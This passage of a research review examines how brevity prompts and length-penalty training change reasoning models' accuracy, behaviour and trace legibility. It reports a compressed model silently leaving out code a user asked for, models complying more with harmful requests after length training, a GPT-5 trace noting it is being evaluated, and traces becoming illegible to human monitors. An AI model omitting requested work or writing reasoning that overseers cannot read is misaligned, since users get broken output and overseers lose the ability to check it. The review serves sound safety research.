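
The untrained model scores 70.4% on AIME 2025 here and 26.3% in the BIRD study, almost certainly mainly because Dong and colleagues stopped every response in the BIRD study at 8,192 tokens. In the tests described earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B normally writes about 15,000 tokens on an AIME problem. A response that hits the limit usually has no final answer and counts as wrong. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) allowed 38,912 tokens and reports 70.0% for the untrained model, which agrees with the model card.

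Shortening responses by any method tends to raise accuracy when the output limit is tight, because more responses finish. This can reverse the apparent effect of brevity. On AIME 2025, the brevity prompt raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 8 points in the BIRD study but lowered it by 7 or 8 on the model card. The rebuilt CRISP raised accuracy by 13 points, while the two versions on the model card lowered it by 5 and 12.

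BIRD's accuracy gains therefore show that the model finishes more problems within 8,192 tokens, which is useful to anyone with such a limit, but they don't show that it reasons better. Even after training, the model scores 42.1%, far below what the untrained model scores with enough tokens to finish.

The same problem may explain a claim in the first CRISP paper. Sang and colleagues reported that training raised MATH-500 accuracy by 9 to 16 points, and concluded that much of what reasoning models write is "actively harmful". But on the model card, the untrained Qwen3-8B already scores 95.7%, so a gain that large is impossible, and training left accuracy unchanged. Both sources report the same 57% reduction in tokens. Tight limits on response length, or a grading program that missed some correct answers, could have lowered the untrained model's score in the paper. The grading program used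 for the card accepts answers in two formats, which might have fixed the second problem.

A length limit can also distort the measured savings. Dong and colleagues leave truncated responses out of their average lengths, which probably makes BIRD look worse. Suppose an untrained model writes responses of 2,000 and 4,000 tokens and hits the limit on two more. Its reported average is 3,000. If training shortens all four responses, to 1,500, 3,000, 6,000 and 7,000 tokens, the reported average rises to 4,375. The true savings on AIME, where the untrained model often hits the limit, may therefore be larger than the table shows.

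Raising the token limit can make baseline responses longer with little change in accuracy. Before any training to shorten its reasoning, DeepSeek-Qwen-7B averaged 10,643 tokens on AIME 2025 in the ConPress study, which allowed 16,000. *Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) allowed 32,768 and measured an average of 14,240, with accuracy differing by only two points. A method tested against the second baseline could report a larger saving without producing shorter responses.

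Dong and colleagues' choice of checkpoint favours the trained models, because they made no such selection for the untrained model or the prompt. They saved a copy of the weights every 25 training steps and, for each benchmark, reported the copy with the highest ratio of accuracy to the logarithm of length. The results in one row of their table may therefore come from different copies, chosen using the same test results that the table reports.

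This matters most on AIME, where each year's set has 30 problems, so one problem is worth more than three points. Robert and Qader cite another self-distillation method whose best copy scored 43.9% on AIME 2025 and whose final copy scored 41.1%. It matters less on MATH-500, where BIRD's ratio levelled off during training well above CRISP's. But the MATH-500 results came from a single response per problem, and the 2.8-point difference between BIRD and the prompt is 14 of the 500 problems.

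### Does training beat the prompt?

The model card is the better evidence on Qwen3-8B, because its limit is high enough for the model to finish and it averages eight responses per problem. On the maths benchmarks, each version of CRISP saved more tokens than its corresponding prompt. Accuracy was about the same as with the prompt on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, where every method lost accuracy, the second version of CRISP produced shorter and more accurate responses than either prompt.

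Outside maths, training has no clear advantage over prompting. On MMLU, both prompts slightly raised accuracy while cutting tokens by 27%, whereas both versions of CRISP slightly lowered accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, the second prompt was more accurate than either version of CRISP and cut tokens by 31%.

The prompt also did well on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. According to FriendliAI's *CRISP DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B v2*, the first prompt raised MATH-500 accuracy from 71.3% to 80.8% with 25% fewer tokens. The matching version of CRISP reached 82.1% with 32% fewer tokens. On both years of AIME, the first prompt gave higher accuracy and shorter responses than either trained version. The second version of CRISP gave slightly longer responses than the untrained model on AIME 2024.

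These results depend on which instruction the developer uses. The revised paper, *CRISP*, reports that general instructions to be concise worked better as training targets than specific token counts. That fits the earlier finding that Qwen3-8B shortens its reasoning when asked, but by nearly the same amount regardless of how large a cut is requested.

### When self-distillation damages long reasoning

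Several studies from 2026 found that self-distillation can make reasoning models worse. In most of them, the teaching copy of the model was given the worked solution, or other information the model won't have when it is used, instead of a brevity instruction. Kaur and colleagues trained five reasoning models this way and tested them on problems from the AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 mathematics competitions. All five lost accuracy. Qwen3-8B's average fell from 63.5% to 57.8%, and Qwen3-1.7B's from 37.2% to 30.8%.

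The trained models did as well as the untrained ones or better with limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but no better and often worse with limits of 32,000 to 38,000, where their responses were much shorter. An evaluation at 8,192 tokens, such as BIRD's, could easily miss this loss.

Training used only the first 4,096 tokens of each response, which may have made the models lose the ability to reason at length, but this can't be the whole cause. Kaur and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to match a larger model under the same limit. The small model's average rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when the larger model had only the problem, but fell to 35.0% when the larger model also had the solution. A teacher with the solution doesn't need to explore, and a model that copies its confidence loses exploration that it still needs.

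The copy in CRISP and BIRD has no such advantage, because a brevity instruction contains nothing about the answer. Kaur and colleagues treat CRISP as a separate kind of method, and their results don't directly show that it does harm. But the model card reports a similar pattern, with no loss of accuracy on MATH-500 and a loss of up to 12 points on AIME 2025. The untrained model also lost accuracy on AIME 2025 when it followed the brevity prompt, so training may just have copied a weakness that the instruction already caused.

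Whether the training examples are correct also seems to matter. In *OPSD Compresses What RLVR Teaches*, Kim and Lee applied self-distillation separately to questions a model had answered correctly and questions it had answered incorrectly. Training on the correct responses made the model much briefer and preserved its accuracy, while training on the incorrect ones reduced its accuracy. They conclude that self-distillation is better at removing redundancy from long traces than at correcting mistakes. BIRD keeps only correct responses in its imitation stage, but CRISP and BIRD's matching stage also train on incorrect ones. Removing those might reduce the losses on hard problems, but Kim and Lee's result may not carry over because the copy of the model they used as a teacher had extra information about the problem.

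Self-distillation is also unpredictable in general. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, tested models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on maths and coding. They found that it improved the models only under narrow conditions. Otherwise, it made responses longer with no benefit, steadily reduced accuracy, or led to collapse.

### The short reasoning was already there

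TALE-PT, ConPress, CRISP and BIRD all take their first short traces, or their first target probabilities, from the model before this training, so none needs a person or a stronger model to demonstrate brief reasoning. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation* (Ruan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead scores each token by how much more likely it is under an instruction to think lightly than under one to think heavily, and trains the model to favour tokens with high scores. In one version, both sets of probabilities come from the model's own starting weights.

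Before training, a short instruction, or even an unrelated sum, can make brief and correct traces common. This finding is stronger than the trivial point that the model can produce them, since a language model gives some probability to almost any text. Training on such traces mostly changes when the model reasons briefly, because it already had the ability. Reinforcement learning with a length penalty, by contrast, gives the model no short trace to copy.

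A developer can therefore learn much about what training will do by testing the prompt first. BIRD's imitation stage reproduced the prompt's savings and accuracy, and CRISP's losses on AIME 2025 also appeared under the prompt. If an instruction makes a model leave out something a reader needs or something required to solve a hard problem, training on the results is likely to make that omission the default.

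After repeated rounds of matching, the prompt is a less reliable guide to the model's traces. BIRD's final MATH-500 responses were just over half as long as those the instruction had produced. Another prompt might have drawn traces that short from the untrained model, as ConPress suggests, but training didn't require anyone to find that prompt or check what it left out.

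## Does shortening change how a model reasons and behaves, or only how much it writes?

A trace can get shorter because the model uses fewer words for the same steps, or because it takes fewer steps. Arora and Zanette asked DeepSeek-Qwen-7B to add 1 and 1, and its trace ran to more than a page, with references to apples, fingers, a number line, Boolean algebra, Python and Euclid. After they trained the model with their strongest length penalty, its trace was three sentences long, which was enough for such a simple sum. But the same training cut the model's responses to GSM8K's grade-school problems from 1,626 tokens to 106 and its accuracy from 92.6% to 82.3%, so some of the text lost on those problems had been useful.

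Accuracy only reveals changes that make an answer wrong. A model with shortened reasoning might also check its work less, skip parts of a task or change which requests it refuses, and a maths benchmark would not show these changes.

### An experiment on side effects

In early 2026, two researchers spent about two weeks looking for changes in how shortened models reason and behave. They trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on about 2,400 maths problems with Arora and Zanette's reward, which penalises length only when the answer is correct. The penalty counted tokens in both the trace and the answer. They also trained versions with the penalty set to zero, because reinforcement learning on maths might itself change a model's behaviour.

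Most of the tests used a model trained for 100 steps with a penalty strength (α) of 0.4. The most compressed model was trained for another 60 steps at 0.6. Training cut Qwen3-4B's output to about 15% of its original length, and couldn't cut it much further without damaging the model's abilities. Accuracy on AIME 2025 held up, but each checkpoint was tested with only one response to each of the 30 problems, so a loss of several points would be hard to detect.

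*Beyond Token Length* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which training with another length reward, ShorterBetter, shrank a 7B model's thinking section until it was empty. Performance was stable for the first 200 steps and later got worse. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) offers an explanation. Early in training, shorter responses were more often correct, but this correlation weakened as the penalty continued. A penalty may therefore remove redundant text at first and useful reasoning later, so a finding of no harm applies only to the amount of shortening tested.

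### Does the model check its work less?

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me check" before going back over a step, and researchers count such phrases to see whether shortening has changed how a model reasons. Arora and Zanette found that the average number of backtracks in a MATH-500 response fell 67%, from 19.14 to 6.39. Most or all of this drop could be due to the responses being shorter, since a shorter text contains fewer of almost every word. Their strongest penalty shortened MATH-500 responses by 57% in their 7B model and 68% in their 1.5B model.

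The same problem affects *LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which tests a length penalty that tightens when responses are too long and relaxes when they are short enough. The researchers trained DeepSeek-Qwen-1.5B with this penalty and counted three kinds of words in its responses to AIME problems. The average response shrank from 16,900 tokens to 6,200. Dividing the counts by these lengths gives the rates in the last two columns.

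| Kind of word | Per response, before | Per response, after | Per 1,000 tokens, before | Per 1,000 tokens, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethinking ("recheck", "wait") | 9.4 | 3.7 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Summing up ("so", "therefore") | 63.5 | 26 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Planning ("first", "step") | 30.5 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

After training, rethinking words became slightly more common relative to the rest of the text, and planning words were the only kind that decreased proportionally more than the text's length. If anything, this is evidence against Li and colleagues' conclusion that training reduced redundant rethinking and preserved essential planning.

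Other methods do seem to make models backtrack less, even allowing for length. Deng and colleagues trained models on the short traces the models wrote when a prompt contained several questions, then measured how often each kind of phrase appeared per 100 words. Exploration and verification phrases became much rarer, while planning phrases barely changed. Training with the reward in *ExpThink* cut the number of words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively" by 79% and the number of reasoning steps by 63%, so these words became about 43% rarer per step.

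Measuring how often a word appears per token can also mislead. The two researchers found that their models wrote "wait" less often per token in correct maths responses as training with the length penalty went on. The reason seems to be that the longest correct response to a problem usually contains more "waits" per token than the shortest one, so a reward for short responses discourages the word. But on multiple-choice questions where the model followed a hint in the prompt, the rate was about the same with and without the penalty. Among short traces on those questions, the rate was higher with the penalty than without it.

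Results like these are compatible because training changes the mix of short and long traces. Suppose a model writes ten traces before training and ten after:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of 1,000 tokens | 5, with 2 "waits" each | 9, with 3 "waits" each |
| Traces of 4,000 tokens | 5, with 20 "waits" each | 1, with 20 "waits" |
| "Waits" per trace | 11 | 4.7 |
| "Waits" per 1,000 tokens | 4.4 | 3.6 |

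In this made-up example, the number of "waits" per trace falls by 57% and the rate per token by 18%, but traces of the same length contain at least as many "waits" as before. Someone monitoring the model may care most about the number per trace, since each "wait" is a chance to see it reconsider. Comparing traces of similar length is a better way to find out whether the model's habits have changed.

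None of these measures directly captures whether a model checks its work. A model can write "wait" or test a result, and do either without the other. JetBrains penalised the word directly in training, so a count of "waits" would be a poor measure of how carefully the resulting model works.

### Cutting the search as well as the checks

Another way to see what training removes is to find where in the trace the cuts fall. Deng and colleagues located the first correct answer in each of DeepSeek-Qwen-7B's traces and counted the tokens before and after it:

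| | Before the first correct answer | After it |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1,681 → 1,038 (−38%) | 1,320 → 365 (−72%) |
| AIME 2025 | 7,791 → 5,480 (−30%) | 771 → 609 (−21%) |

On MATH-500, the trained model mostly stopped going over answers it had already found. On AIME, it had done little of this before training, and over 90% of the reduction in length came from the search for the answer. The same training can therefore remove mostly repetition on easy problems but mostly problem-solving on hard ones.

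*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) interprets a similar change more reassuringly. Its untrained model often rechecked correct calculations, using 200 to 500 tokens each time, while the trained model went straight to the answer. The paper calls this "syntactic" rather than "semantic" compression because the removed text added no new mathematics. The evidence is seven problems that the researchers picked to illustrate how the method works.

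That description also depends on hindsight. A check that confirms a correct result adds nothing to the solution, but when the model runs the check, the result could still be wrong. A model that stops checking changes what it does as well as how much it writes, and the change will matter on problems where its first result is wrong.

### Missing code and curt refusals

The two researchers' clearest example of changed behaviour comes from programming. They gave Qwen3-4B a class (a group of related functions) and asked it to make one of the functions standalone and return the complete revised code. They collected 50 responses per task from the original model, a version trained without a length penalty and their most compressed version.

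On two of the tasks, the compressed model's success rate dropped sharply. It wrote the new standalone function correctly and started copying out the class, but often stopped where the function used to be, leaving out the remaining code, none of which needed changes. When the researchers reordered the class so that some of the later code did need changing, performance recovered fully.

The researchers see this as a mild kind of laziness, since the model made the important edits and skipped only the copying. That seems too generous, because they had asked for the complete code, and a user who replaced the old file with the model's output would have deleted working functions. A language model that read the traces also couldn't detect that code would be missing.

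This happened after training only on maths problems, where there was no code to leave out. Applying the penalty to answer tokens probably contributed, because it rewarded shorter answers. Penalising only the trace might avoid the problem, though the researchers didn't test this. They found a similar shortcut in a spelling test, which a later section covers along with their results on hints.

The models refused more curtly, but about as often. The researchers gave 2,500 requests involving fraud and deception to three models, including Arora and Zanette's length-trained DeepSeek-Qwen-7B. A language model then sorted the responses into full compliance, compliance with caveats, refusal with an explanation and curt refusal. The researchers expected both full compliance and curt refusal to rise, since neither requires an explanation, but only curt refusals did. With α at 0.4, they rose by roughly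 5 percentage points in Qwen3-4B, 8 in DeepSeek-Qwen-7B and 3 in Nemotron, mostly replacing refusals with explanations. Compliance changed little, and not in the same direction for every model.

Training with the penalty did not obviously change how Qwen3-4B handled ordinary conversations. The researchers compared its answers to 100 real user requests from the WildBench collection after training with and without the penalty. A language model checked the answers for confident falsehoods, confusion or wavering, hostile language, and too much or too little information. The two versions scored almost the same on all four. This rules out a drastic change but not a small one, since a fault that doubled from 3% to 6% of answers would appear in only three more answers out of 100. The test also used the milder penalty and did not examine the traces.

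### The same model, prompted and trained

The two researchers didn't test a brevity prompt. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison of how prompting and training affect behaviour. It tested several ways of shortening reasoning on the same models. For the prompting test, the researchers added "Be concise." to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. The trained models included both versions of L1, which rewards a model for meeting a target length (L1-Exact) or staying under one (L1-Max).

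They used two safety tests. HarmBench has 400 harmful requests, and the score is the share of responses that Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect harmful content, classifies as safe. AgentHarm has 176 harmful tasks that require several steps and the use of tools, and the score is how much of the work the model completes, so lower is safer. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Qwen3-8B | HarmBench, safe responses | HarmBench, tokens per trace | AgentHarm, completion |
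|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68.8% | 682 | 55.5% |
| "Be concise" | 63.0% | 880 | 52.0% |
| L1-Exact | 58.8% | 553 | 61.7% |
| L1-Max | 58.0% | 505 | 61.3% |

L1 made the model less safe on both tests. The prompt had mixed effects, lowering the HarmBench score by almost six points but also lowering the completion of harmful tasks. The lower completion may reflect the model stopping long tasks early to keep its output short, rather than refusing more often.

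The prompt made the HarmBench traces 29% longer, so shorter reasoning can't explain the drop in safe responses. It also lengthened HarmBench traces by 40% in DeepSeek-Qwen-7B and by 77% in DeepScaleR-1.5B, although their scores hardly changed. Zeng and colleagues didn't test an unrelated instruction of similar length, such as one about formatting, so it is unclear whether the request for brevity affected Qwen3-8B's refusals or any extra line in the system prompt would have done the same.

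Some of the differences may also be due to chance. With 400 requests and one response to each, a gap of less than about seven points could easily be random if the responses are independent. By that standard, the 10-point drop with L1 is probably real, but the drop with the prompt and the gap between the prompt and L1 are uncertain. Comparing the models request by request might settle this. The AgentHarm differences are even less certain, because the 176 tasks are variations on only 44.

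Llama Guard's mistakes add some uncertainty, since it disagreed with human reviewers on about 10% of a sample of 513 responses. Its errors mostly cancelled out in the total, with Llama Guard labeling 205 responses unsafe and the reviewers 195. But the results are pooled, so they don't show whether Llama Guard makes more mistakes on terse responses.

### Questions with no answer

Zeng and colleagues also gave the models a passage and a question that can't be answered from it, and measured how often each model acknowledged this. The table gives this rate, followed by the average trace length in tokens.

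| Model | Unchanged | "Be concise" | L1-Exact | L1-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 51.0%, 1,125 | 48.8%, 1,032 | 34.6%, 395 | 36.6%, 409 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 60.2%, 373 | 60.4%, 355 | 56.4%, 362 | 58.4%, 343 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8%, 523 | 73.4%, 518 | 79.0%, 373 | 76.2%, 326 |

Training with L1 lowered DeepScaleR-1.5B's score by 14 to 16 points, while prompting lowered it by about two. L1 also shortened the traces much more, by about 64% compared with 8% for the prompt. Both methods lowered the score by roughly two points for every 100 tokens they removed, so a prompt that shortened the traces as much as L1 did might have lowered the score as much. Nobody has tried such a prompt on this test, and a two-point loss is too small to extrapolate from with confidence.

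The larger models don't show the same pattern. L1-Exact lowered DeepSeek-Qwen-7B's score by nearly four points while removing only 11 tokens, and raised Qwen3-8B's by three while removing 150.

Prompting for shorter reasoning sometimes led to lower accuracy than training for it. On a multiple-choice test in 29 languages, the prompt lowered DeepSeek-Qwen-7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 30.6%, while the trained L1 versions scored about 39%. On Qwen3-8B, both approaches raised accuracy by one to three points.

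### Is length the cause?

Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons why compressing a model's reasoning might make it less safe. Training might overwrite the weights that make the model refuse harmful requests, which earlier research found can happen even with harmless fine-tuning. Or the model might use its trace to consider whether a request is harmful, and a shorter trace might leave this out. If the second explanation is right, methods that produce equally short traces should reduce safety by similar amounts.

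Their own results suggest otherwise, since models with traces of similar length differed in safety. Two of the models they tested, both made by merging a reasoning model with others, wrote traces of 438 and 439 tokens on HarmBench, but one gave safe responses to 75.2% of requests and the other to 64.0%. The original reasoning model scored 71.5% with 1,378 tokens. On Qwen3-8B, a version of TokenSkip scored 65.3% with 500 tokens per trace, while L1-Max scored 58.0% with 505.

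Zeng and colleagues also trained models on pairs of responses in which the better one was also the shorter. This raised the safety score of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the same model they used for merging, from 71.5% to 82.2% and cut its traces by 73%. On Qwen3-8B, the score fell by almost four points and the traces hardly got shorter. The pairs came from two general preference datasets, not maths problems, and may have taught the model something about safety directly.

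There is also evidence that longer reasoning can make models less safe. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) found that when ordinary models were induced to reason at length, their safety scores fell under every kind of attack tested. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee a safer answer, though in some cases it may give the model room to reconsider a harmful request.

So the effect on refusals seems to depend more on how a method changes the weights than on how much it shortens the trace. The prompt's effect on Qwen3-8B, if real, needs another explanation, because the weights stayed the same and the traces got longer.

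A score that combines safety and length can hide these differences. Zeng and colleagues calculate an efficiency score for each test:

```
E = (score / original score)² × √(original length / length)
```

An E above 1 is meant to indicate a net benefit. In a shortened version of QwQ-32B-Preview, HarmBench traces fell from 1,718 tokens to 847, and the share of safe responses fell from 64.2% to 54.2%. Its E is 1.02, which indicates a slight net benefit despite the 10-point drop in safe responses. Zeng and colleagues also recommend reporting the plain differences, which seem much more useful here.

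### What a fair comparison would need

Researchers would have to match trace lengths on the behavioural test itself to learn whether prompting and training affect behaviour differently at the same length. Matching them on maths problems wouldn't be enough, because "Be concise" shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 10% on the multilingual test but lengthened them on HarmBench. Adjusting the training, for example by using an earlier checkpoint, may be easier than adjusting the prompt, because the length of Qwen3-8B's traces changes only a little with the size of the cut a prompt requests.

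Equal averages aren't enough either, as the example with the "waits" shows. The comparison has to be between responses to the same question. Picking out the original model's short traces and comparing them with the trained model's can mislead, because the original model may write short traces mainly on easy questions.

*Concise-9B* (2026) tested whether training a model to reason briefly affects its accuracy beyond making it stop sooner. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to reason more briefly and recorded how long its reasoning was on each problem in a hard set. They then took the original model's answer at the same length in its own trace, forcing one if it hadn't finished. The trained model got 930 problems right and the original got 866, though the two should have scored about the same if training had only taught the model to stop sooner.

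Forcing an answer puts the original model at a disadvantage, since a trace that ends naturally is more likely to have reached a conclusion. To measure this effect, the researchers ran the original model three more times and compared those responses with its forced answers in the same way. The new runs did better by 9, 17 and 32 problems, an average of 19. That leaves a gain of about 45 problems that early stopping can't explain, with a 95% confidence interval of 17 to 73. Training had made the model reach correct answers sooner, which is a change in how it reasons. But when both models could write up to 80,000 tokens, the trained one solved 25 fewer of the hard problems.

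The same approach could work for refusals, but it would need two controls. One is a model given the same training without a length penalty, which the two researchers included and Zeng and colleagues did not. The other is a prompt with an unrelated instruction, which neither study included.

Researchers would also have to decide whether to match the number of tokens or the reasoning they contain. *DRT* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, compared its own much denser style with concise traces written in ordinary sentences. The same reasoning steps took about 20% more tokens in sentences, and cutting the sentences to the same length as the dense traces meant leaving out some of the intermediate reasoning. The study used both versions. A comparison of prompting and training may also need both versions if one method produces terse notation and the other full sentences.

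Finally, the tests would have to be larger. Researchers would need about 1,500 requests per condition instead of 400 to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between the prompt's 63% and L1's 58%, assuming independent responses. They would also need to test more than one or two models, since L1 sharply lowered DeepScaleR-1.5B's score on unanswerable questions but slightly raised Qwen3-8B's.

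## Can people still read the shortened reasoning?

A trace can contain every step of the reasoning and still be hard to read if the model writes in abbreviations, private jargon or a mixture of languages. But a short trace can also be easy to read. After Arora and Zanette trained DeepSeek-Qwen-7B to reason more briefly, its three sentences about 1 + 1 were easier to follow than the page it had written before.

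### Unreadable on request

Several of the 31 prompts that Lee and colleagues compared immediately make a model's reasoning hard to read. The table shows the start of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's response to a question about the mathematical group Z18, followed by its averages over 500 maths questions.

| Instruction | Start of the response | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only use bullet points | Z18 is the group of integers modulo | 167 | 75.8% |
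| Do not use proper grammar | lemme help u with this z18 is group | 172 | 76.8% |
| Do not use any spaces or line breaks | TheorderofagroupZnisthesame | 187 | 76.8% |
| Shorten words wherever possible | Slvng fr rdr f Z18: Z18 = grp f ntgrs | 220 | 77.2% |

The last response begins "Solving for order of Z18: Z18 = group of integers". Abbreviating words made the text harder to read, and it used more tokens than bullet points for all five models tested. GPT-4o mini used 259 tokens with abbreviations and 128 with bullet points, and it scored six points lower with abbreviations. A common word is usually a single token, but an unusual string such as "ntgrs" takes several. Users who want to save tokens can therefore choose a readable style with little or no drawback.

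*Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) deliberately gives up human readability. The prompt has a model compress a document for another language model, using the densest word from any human language and replacing phrases with symbols and emoji. One compressed court judgment about a property sale contains "π&Δ1 sign K for 🏠". American lawyers write π, Δ and K for plaintiff, defendant and contract, so this means that the buyer and the developer signed a contract for a home.

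Zhu and colleagues tested this style on ten long passages with three questions each. They first applied the Dale-Chall formula, which rates English text as harder when its sentences are longer and more of its words are unfamiliar. The originals scored 10.3 and the compressed versions scored 16.7. Ordinary summaries scored 13.5, so condensing the text in plain English would account for about half of the increase. The formula also wasn't designed for emoji or Chinese characters.

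Their test with readers is better evidence. University students found the compressed passages harder than the originals and answered fewer questions about them correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still highly accurate on the compressed passages.

How well a model could read the compressed text depended on which model had written it. In a separate test with 214 questions, Gemini answered 97% correctly from the original passages, 93% from GPT-5.4's compressed versions and 77% from Kimi's. Kimi's versions may have scored lower because they left information out or because they were hard to read, and this test doesn't separate the two causes.

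A similar prompt might change reasoning traces less than it changed these documents, because reasoning models often don't follow instructions about how to write their traces. The effect of any prompt also ends when the user drops the instruction and starts a new conversation.

### Unreadable without being asked

Some reasoning models write illegible passages without being told to. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, used an AI judge to look for meaningless text in the reasoning of 14 models. DeepSeek-R1, its sibling R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their traces, then gave coherent answers. Claude models' traces were more legible. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to write less legible traces, and harder questions produced more illegible text.

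Jose also cut traces off at a legibility threshold, which reduced accuracy by 53%. This suggests the illegible passages helped the model answer correctly, though cutting a trace short usually lowers accuracy even when the lost text is readable. People also disagree about how common such passages are, since others who have read many of R1's traces say the traces are usually legible.

Roytburg measured how well two small models could finish a problem after reading only part of a trace, and R1 did well. The table ranks six of the 12 models tested on trace length, where 1 is the shortest, and on how much their traces helped the small models, where 1 is the most helpful.

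| Model | Its own accuracy | Rank for shortness | Rank for helping weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

R1 can rank third here and still write the nonsense that Jose found, because a small model can use the clear parts of a long trace and ignore the rest. Roytburg also used only problems that all 12 models had solved, which would exclude many of the hard questions where Jose found the most illegible text.

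Short traces mostly helped weaker models less than long ones did. This is partly because half of a short trace contains less text than half of a long one. But the models' rankings stayed fairly similar after adjusting for length (a correlation of 0.73). A low rank may also come from skipped steps rather than unclear wording. Because the comparison is between different models, it can't show what happens when a developer shortens one model's traces.

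### Samples from OpenAI and Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published excerpts from GPT-5's traces in 2025. Some are clipped but clear, such as "So they want to evaluate if we refuse properly." In another, GPT-5 writes while coding that "we also must ensure marinade". METR saw "marinade" many times and couldn't determine what it meant. Other excerpts contain "overshadow" and "illusions" where neither word makes sense.

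People tend to publish the strangest excerpts, but the odd words were common in at least one model. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in traces from o3, GPT-5's predecessor, as in ordinary web text.

OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex reports Apollo's finding that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context, so a reader with a translation tool could follow many of these passages. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent report from the ARC Prize Foundation that GPT-6 Astra planned its moves in puzzle games in an algebraic shorthand it had invented.

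Claude's traces have also become harder to read since Jose's study. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which have the same weights, describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than earlier models'. The text is often telegraphic or full of jargon, and rarely, it is almost completely illegible. People who tried the model before its release also complained that its writing was dense and that the model explained less of its work.

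The worst cases came from a card puzzle used in training. Mythos 5 started in ordinary language, but in most of the episodes with long reasoning its writing gradually became incomprehensible. The published sample is full of arrows, hyphens and skull emoji. One phrase, "J♦-THE-NEW-CANCER", seems to mean that the jack of diamonds is now the main obstacle.

The model usually returned to normal writing shortly before using a tool or replying to a person. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand training transcripts and found illegible reasoning in only a few kinds of task, after the model had been working for a long time.

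### Why do traces become hard to read?

Researchers disagree about why reasoning traces become hard to read, and only one of the three main explanations is pressure to be brief: a length penalty rewards a model for dropping articles, then verbs, then parts of words. DeepSeek-V3.2 seems to fit this explanation. DeepSeek trained it with a length penalty, and its sentences lose verbs and even the spaces between list items as its traces get longer.

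A model's shorthand doesn't reliably save tokens. In puzzles about the order of events named after animals, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote "Dg" for dog and "Fs" for fish, although each abbreviation takes two tokens and each full word takes one. One passage of its shorthand took 92 tokens, but would have taken 89 with the words written out. Mythos 5's rows of skulls don't appear to save tokens either.

A length penalty can still favor abbreviations that take more tokens than the full words, because it applies to the length of the whole response. People's rough notes leave out explanations and also contain abbreviations. If a model's note-like traces are shorter overall, training will favor the entire style, including the abbreviations that add tokens.

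The second explanation is drift. When the reward depends only on the final answer, nothing keeps the trace in ordinary language, so harmless changes of style can accumulate. The usual example is R1-Zero, which mixed languages without being asked. R1 and QwQ also fit this explanation. They wrote some of the longest traces in Roytburg's comparison, so a lack of space is unlikely to explain their nonsense. Mythos 5 returns to normal writing just before it replies, which also fits if readability matters more to the reward there.

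The main objection to the drift explanation is that many models still write clear English after extensive reinforcement learning. Supporters reply that developers may have trained those models' traces to be readable, which outsiders usually can't check. That may be true, but it makes the explanation hard to test, because it can account for both legible and illegible traces. Training the traces directly may not help keep them readable. Researchers who compared o3 before and after its safety training, which included examples of reasoning, report that the endlessly repeated words appeared mostly after that training.

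The third explanation is that models inherit these habits from human notes or older models. The π, Δ and K in Zhu and colleagues' example come from lawyers' shorthand. DeepSeek-V3.2's traces occasionally contain a Chinese typing error in which one character replaces another with the same pronunciation. People make this mistake when they type Chinese phonetically. The model doesn't use a keyboard, so it probably learned the error from human text.

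Inheritance from an older model might also explain why GPT-5 and o3 share odd words, though OpenAI may have built both on the same underlying model. Inheritance can't explain how "marinade" got its meaning, whatever that is, in the first model that used it.

More than one of these causes could affect the same model. Outsiders can't separate the effects of length penalties from those of rewarding correct answers in commercial models, because a developer may use both and rarely describes either in detail. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The undisclosed training that made Astra briefer may also have included a length penalty.

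Anthropic's summary of its findings doesn't explain why Mythos 5's reasoning is denser. The company asked an older Claude model to check the assessment against internal discussions, and that model's review lists legibility among the regressions. According to the review, Anthropic had expected some of the regressions as a result of improving other aspects of Mythos 5, but the review doesn't identify which ones.

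These models' odd language is therefore poor evidence of how brevity training affects legibility. A better test would be to train copies of one model with and without a length penalty, as the two researchers did in their study of side effects, and then have people read both sets of traces.

### Training with a weaker partner

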